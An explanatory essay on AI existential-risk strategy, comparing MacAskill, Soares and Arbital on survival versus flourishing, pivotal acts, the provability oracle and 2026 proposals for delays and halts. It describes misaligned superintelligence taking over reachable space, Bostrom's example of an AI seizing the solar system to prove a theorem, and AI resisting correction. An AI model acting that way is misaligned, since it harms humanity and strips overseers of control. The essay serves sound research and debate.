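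If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, guaranteeing survival adds (1 − S) × F and perfecting the outcome adds S × (1 − F). These gains are equal when S equals F. Otherwise, raising the lower number to 100% adds more value. Someone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky might put survival at 10% and expect aligned AI to achieve 90% of the best future's value. Then guaranteeing survival adds 81% of that value, and perfecting the outcome adds 1%. The arithmetic can't settle the argument with Arbital, which depends on the estimates of S and F.

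The factor of 36 also compares two complete solutions, and nobody can currently offer either. In MacAskill's main example, a gain of one percentage point in flourishing is worth eight times as much as the same gain in survival. He concedes that work on flourishing may well be harder, and concludes only that flourishing and survival have roughly similar priority.

MacAskill thinks a surviving future could be worth as little as 10% because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. People could likewise reach a near-best future if they come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about, or if only some of them do and they can trade with everyone else.

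The essay gives reasons to doubt that people will widely agree. People with very different views all want health and wealth, but mainly because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences will want very different lives. Longer reflection might drive people further apart, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress also gives little reassurance, since it often happened because mistreated people spoke up for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds might be designed never to do.

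So the authors place more hope in trade and compromise. MacAskill had once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at under 1% of its potential. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and more detailed analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These numbers are personal judgements, and the tenfold change suggests that people know very little about this question.

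### Could the value of the future fall somewhere in the middle?

Bostrom suggested that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works best if futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy, and includes in its definition that nothing we do could produce a future in between.

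If the claim is false, the rule can recommend harmful actions. The paper describes a hypothetical world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian rule and reduce the value of all later civilization by 5%. The world would keep 99% of its expected value without the government and 95% with it, yet the rule favours the government.

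Bostrom mentioned one of the three main arguments for a sharp split in long-term outcomes: any sufficiently good civilization would gradually approach the best path, much as a planet's gravity captures a passing object. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Another argument is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. A hundred billion free and happy people living on a restored Earth sounds close to perfect, and few of us would risk that for a small chance of something bigger. But it's much harder to believe that there is a limit to how bad the future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If there is no such limit, some bad futures could be enormously worse than others, and a tiny chance of a vast hell could outweigh all the good that survival might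 bring.

The third argument is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than nearly all others, so a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably refuse to give up ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. The authors remain agnostic, which is sensible because human brains did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

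Their best objection, which applies even if the third argument is right, is that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If one group held 30% of the reachable stars and used them perfectly while everyone else wasted theirs, the future would have about 30% of its potential value. If defenders have the advantage, that division could last forever, and giving better values slightly more influence beforehand would improve the outcome slightly. The objection is weaker if thousands of groups share space, because their differences would average out and nobody today could do much to change the total.

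Some of this is compatible with Arbital's argument, which doesn't require every future to be either wonderful or worthless. If most of the ways to lock in a flawed future lost, say, nine tenths of the value, preventing them would still come first. But that claim has to be argued case by case, and accepting it means counting many stable and fairly pleasant futures as catastrophes.

MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Society would deliberately stay in this state for a while. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* says this might involve keeping many options open, helping people reflect on their values, and making the arrangement stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

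### Soares's seven outcomes

Nate Soares drew up a finer scale in 2022, with help from a colleague, to explain his expectations. "Reachable space" here means everything we could settle before cosmic expansion or the borders of an advanced alien civilization stopped us.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of potential value |
| Weak utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling reachable space with magnificent human civilizations |
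| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse again, though no worse than nothing, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | As above, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics permits |

Soares applied the scale to four scenarios. Humans might learn to aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want, or might somehow never develop advanced AI or much greater intelligence of their own. A random alien species that had solved its own alignment problem might take over. Or humans might build a misaligned superintelligence, which he expected to turn reachable space into a "valueless wasteland".

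A commenter was surprised by Soares's confidence in the unconscious outcome in that last case, and gave it only 60%, with 30% for weak dystopia and 10% for conscious meh. The commenter reasoned that developers train AIs to predict humans or meet other human-related targets, so a misaligned AI might fill space with minds that resemble ours and suffer. The reply was that a conscious mind is a very specific thing to build, and far more of the things an AI might come to want through such training would be unconscious.

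Soares expected aliens to do much better than misaligned AI, though he put the odds at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious. Their values matter because he also expected aliens to decide what happens if humans never build superintelligence. In that case, he gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned alien AI would, and a 20% chance that we would keep control. These guesses depend on others, including that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

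He thought giving up superintelligence would lose most of the future's value even if no aliens came. Humans have fewer than ten slots of working memory, and he doubted they could work out how to use a galaxy as well as minds that can attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. He expected that ordinary humans with enough time and freedom to spread would do a lot of good with the stars, but orders of magnitude less than they could with aligned superintelligence.

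Another commenter complained that "humans with aligned superintelligence" is good by definition. The complaint is fair, and it explains much of the disagreement between Soares and MacAskill. Soares's first scenario assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming AI at what "we" would ideally want. MacAskill's estimate is low largely because of those problems, such as whether people would agree after reflection and whether those with power would act on the answer.

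Soares warned against giving up superintelligence forever, but he supported delaying it until people know how to align it. Even a delay of centuries would use up only a small part of a future that could last for billions of years.

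## Which routes to a good future pass the article's test?

Soares's case for delay depends on people using the time to learn how to align AI. Arbital's article on the value achievement dilemma sets a similar condition for any alternative to aligned AI: if the alternative works, we must be able to see how to get from there to a good future.

### The problems and the routes

The article arranges the field as a tree, with the dilemma at the top and three problems directly below it: AI alignment, value selection and intelligence amplification. Intelligence amplification means making smarter humans, "preferably without driving them insane" or making evil ones. Alignment has subproblems, such as getting an AI to recognize which outcomes are valuable and making sure it doesn't resist when its makers correct a mistake.

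Arbital names three events that could lead to a good superintelligent future. Somebody might build a fully aligned autonomous AI and let it pursue good ends. Somebody might build a Task AGI, a general AI that does limited jobs for its operators, and use it to stop anyone else from creating a misaligned AI. Or enhanced humans, perhaps 64 people linked by brain-computer interfaces, might be both able and motivated to solve alignment.

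A fully aligned autonomous AI would resolve the whole dilemma, but its makers would have to get almost everything right. A Task AGI could be aligned much more narrowly, because it would only have to hold off disaster while people worked on the rest. Human enhancement would leave all the alignment work still to be done, but by enhanced people. So although the article asks how to achieve value "by AI or otherwise", all three of its routes involve solving alignment, at least in part.

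### The double test and the proof oracle

An alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would be enough to change our situation, and its success must open a clear path to a good outcome. It isn't enough for a plan to be easier than building a perfect autonomous AI, because building a Task AGI might also be easier than that.

The article's example of a route that fails the test comes from Arbital's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, which sounds safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that it would also be less useful. If it were only 0.01% safer, or 99.9% as hard to build, that wouldn't make up for losing an AI that could protect us from other AIs.

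Alice keeps adding restrictions until Bob is satisfied. In the final design, humans choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. Nobody reads the proof; a separate program checks it and reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.

Bob agrees that this might work, but says the machine is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the machine could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up theorems. Once its researchers knew exactly what they wanted to prove, it had almost never taken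 them more than a week to find out whether it was provable. Alice could let the machine suggest theorems too, but that would remove the restriction that had made it safe.

A reader pointed out that the box is about as powerful as a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution, which makes it more useful than Bob allows. Engineers who want a circuit that meets an exact specification can ask whether there is one whose description starts with 1, then settle each later digit the same way. After a thousand questions, they have a thousand-digit design. But this method requires an exact specification, and nobody has one for a safe superintelligence.

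### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital uses the idea of a pivotal act to judge whether success would open a clear path. The benefits of a pivotal act must still be large a billion years later. *Pivotal act* calls this definition "guarded", meaning that people shouldn't stretch it.

Yudkowsky expected people to want to call their preferred work pivotal. Someone with a grant for AI safety might prefer to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, because they know they can finish that paper. They could then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step might be true, but trucking jobs are only one of many influences on growth, and similar arguments could make almost anything look pivotal.

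Arbital contrasts this with an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each would have more than 800 years to think about alignment. They might still fail, but they could do unhurried work that would otherwise have been impossible.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes. This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so people could give very different estimates of how hard a pivotal act would be. An editor revised the page with Yudkowsky's agreement, and the term now covers only good events that decisively settle a win or make one drastically more likely.

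Arbital also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops the game. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A joker that prevented any ace from ever appearing might also be pivotal, but only if preventing them turned out to be good. A card that made the dealing 1% slower would not be pivotal, nor would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although Arbital calls the latter "highly desirable".

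The page sorts some possible events as follows:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Enhancement that makes the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than anyone alive; a Task AGI that uploads humans or prevents hostile superintelligences |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
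| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market; a very expensive and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points |

Human enhancement appears in all three rows. For alignment, it matters whether enhancement produces people more capable than today's best researchers, and raising everyone else to an IQ of 120 wouldn't do that.

In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that would delay general AI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay could count if it came with a way of using the time. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if there were a plan sure to work as long as humanity survived those six years. Raemon agreed, but said the people stretching the term had no such plan.

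### The Riemann hypothesis falls

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. OpenAI had already solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

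Arbital's classification has held up so far, since proving the hypothesis hasn't solved alignment. But this is a weak test, because only two weeks have passed and mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

We learn even less about Alice's oracle, because a general model helped find this proof and did things the oracle's design rules out. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), so for now people know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why, as they would with an oracle's answer.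 But mathematicians can search this proof for new ideas, whereas Alice's machine would have thrown it away.

A result that does nothing for alignment can still be a warning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This is consistent with Arbital's list, since the proof didn't change the odds of a good outcome but may be a sign that such AI is close. Williams adds that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

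Some researchers do want to use formal proofs to make AI safer. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out an approach in 2024 called guaranteed safe AI, in which a system would come with a proof that it meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. The results of 2026 make such proofs look much more feasible. But somebody would still have to specify what counts as harm and build a model accurate enough for the proof to be useful. If people could do this for an AI powerful enough to hold off misaligned ones, they would have a safe Task AGI, and the approach would pass Arbital's test. Bob's point about MIRI applies here too, because the hard part is knowing what to prove.

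### Waiting, halting and enhancing

Arbital gives no verdict on the main proposals of 2026, so the verdicts below are inferences from the wording of its test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The delay is short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, expects a 60 to 90 day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (*Reacting to Dario’s “We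 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). He also used the group's modelling, so the two estimates aren't independent.

On these figures, the wait would only slow the dealing. The wait would be pivotal if alignment were about four months from a solution, but neither Amodei nor Lifland is that optimistic. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had argued an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

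The wait might help more than one would expect from its length. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that forbids using a new model for capabilities research but allows other uses, so safety researchers could have the best model for two weeks before capabilities researchers do. Amodei also did not offer the wait as a substitute for alignment. It could fail the test and still be a good idea, like the card that raises the chance of a red ace by one percentage point.

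Others want to stop altogether. The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. MIRI now advocates an international halt. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

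A halt is probably safer than the easiest sufficient form of alignment, because nobody would have to trust a powerful new AI. It is much less clear whether a halt would be easier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. An agreement that included China would reduce this danger, but governments would have to enforce it until alignment was solved.

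The other half of the test depends on how the halt is meant to end. A permanent halt would be the joker in Arbital's deck, and Soares thinks that giving up superintelligence would lose most of the future's value. A halt that lasted until people knew how to align AI would avoid that loss, and nobody would need to guess in advance how long it should last. It would still need a research programme with a good chance of success. Without such a programme, a halt looks like a borderline case, much like the world government on Arbital's list.

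Human enhancement could be part of that programme, but today's methods fall far short. Some companies offer genetic predictions of intelligence to help parents choose between IVF embryos. This might add a few IQ points, and the children wouldn't be ready to do research for about twenty years. No existing treatment makes a brilliant adult much more brilliant. Stronger enhancement would meet Arbital's description of a pivotal act, but if it took decades to develop, a halt would probably have to come first.

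### Does it have to be one decisive act?

Some of the best-known criticism, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, concerns who would carry out a pivotal act. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) argues against the view that the first company to build safe general AI should use it to shut down every other project by force. Critch accepts that some other project would probably cause a disaster if the world let them all continue, but argues that a company with such a plan would frighten its rivals into racing harder and would have to hire people willing to destroy other people's property. Critch would prefer companies to demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI.

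One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. People who favour drastic acts usually do so because they don't expect to persuade governments in time. Later events partly support Critch. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. But these measures are still far from enough to prevent a misaligned superintelligence.

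In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022, Critch suggests that many institutions could bring about a pivotal outcome together. For example, several states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system" whose devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI) as his example to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and he thought Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague.

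Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work doesn't remove the coercion. But Critch's argument about races and fear still holds, and it is compatible with Arbital's test, which requires a clear path to a good outcome but not that any one company provide it.

A commenter on Raemon's post thought the concept did harm because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. They pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a single failure doesn't spread, rather than through one heroic intervention. A defender of the concept answered that general AI destroys the world by default, and that we can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to determine whether this case is an exception.

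They disagree mainly about whether small improvements add up. Forty cards that each raised the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 90%, although Arbital wouldn't call any of them pivotal. If forty such cards exist, it would be a mistake to ignore them all while looking for a single big one. Raemon partly agreed, and thought a group of plans might work together even if none was enough alone. But many plans that sound vaguely helpful wouldn't get us out of danger even in combination, so someone still has to check whether their combined effect is large enough.

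Even if a limited AI safely shut down every competing project, the people in charge of it could come under pressure to launch a permanent, autonomous successor before anyone had properly examined its goal. They might choose a way of combining everyone's wishes that had a hidden flaw, and humanity might die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. The shutdown could still count as pivotal, because the definition requires only a drastic rise in the chance of success. But it might leave little time to look for such flaws, so people would have good reason to start now.
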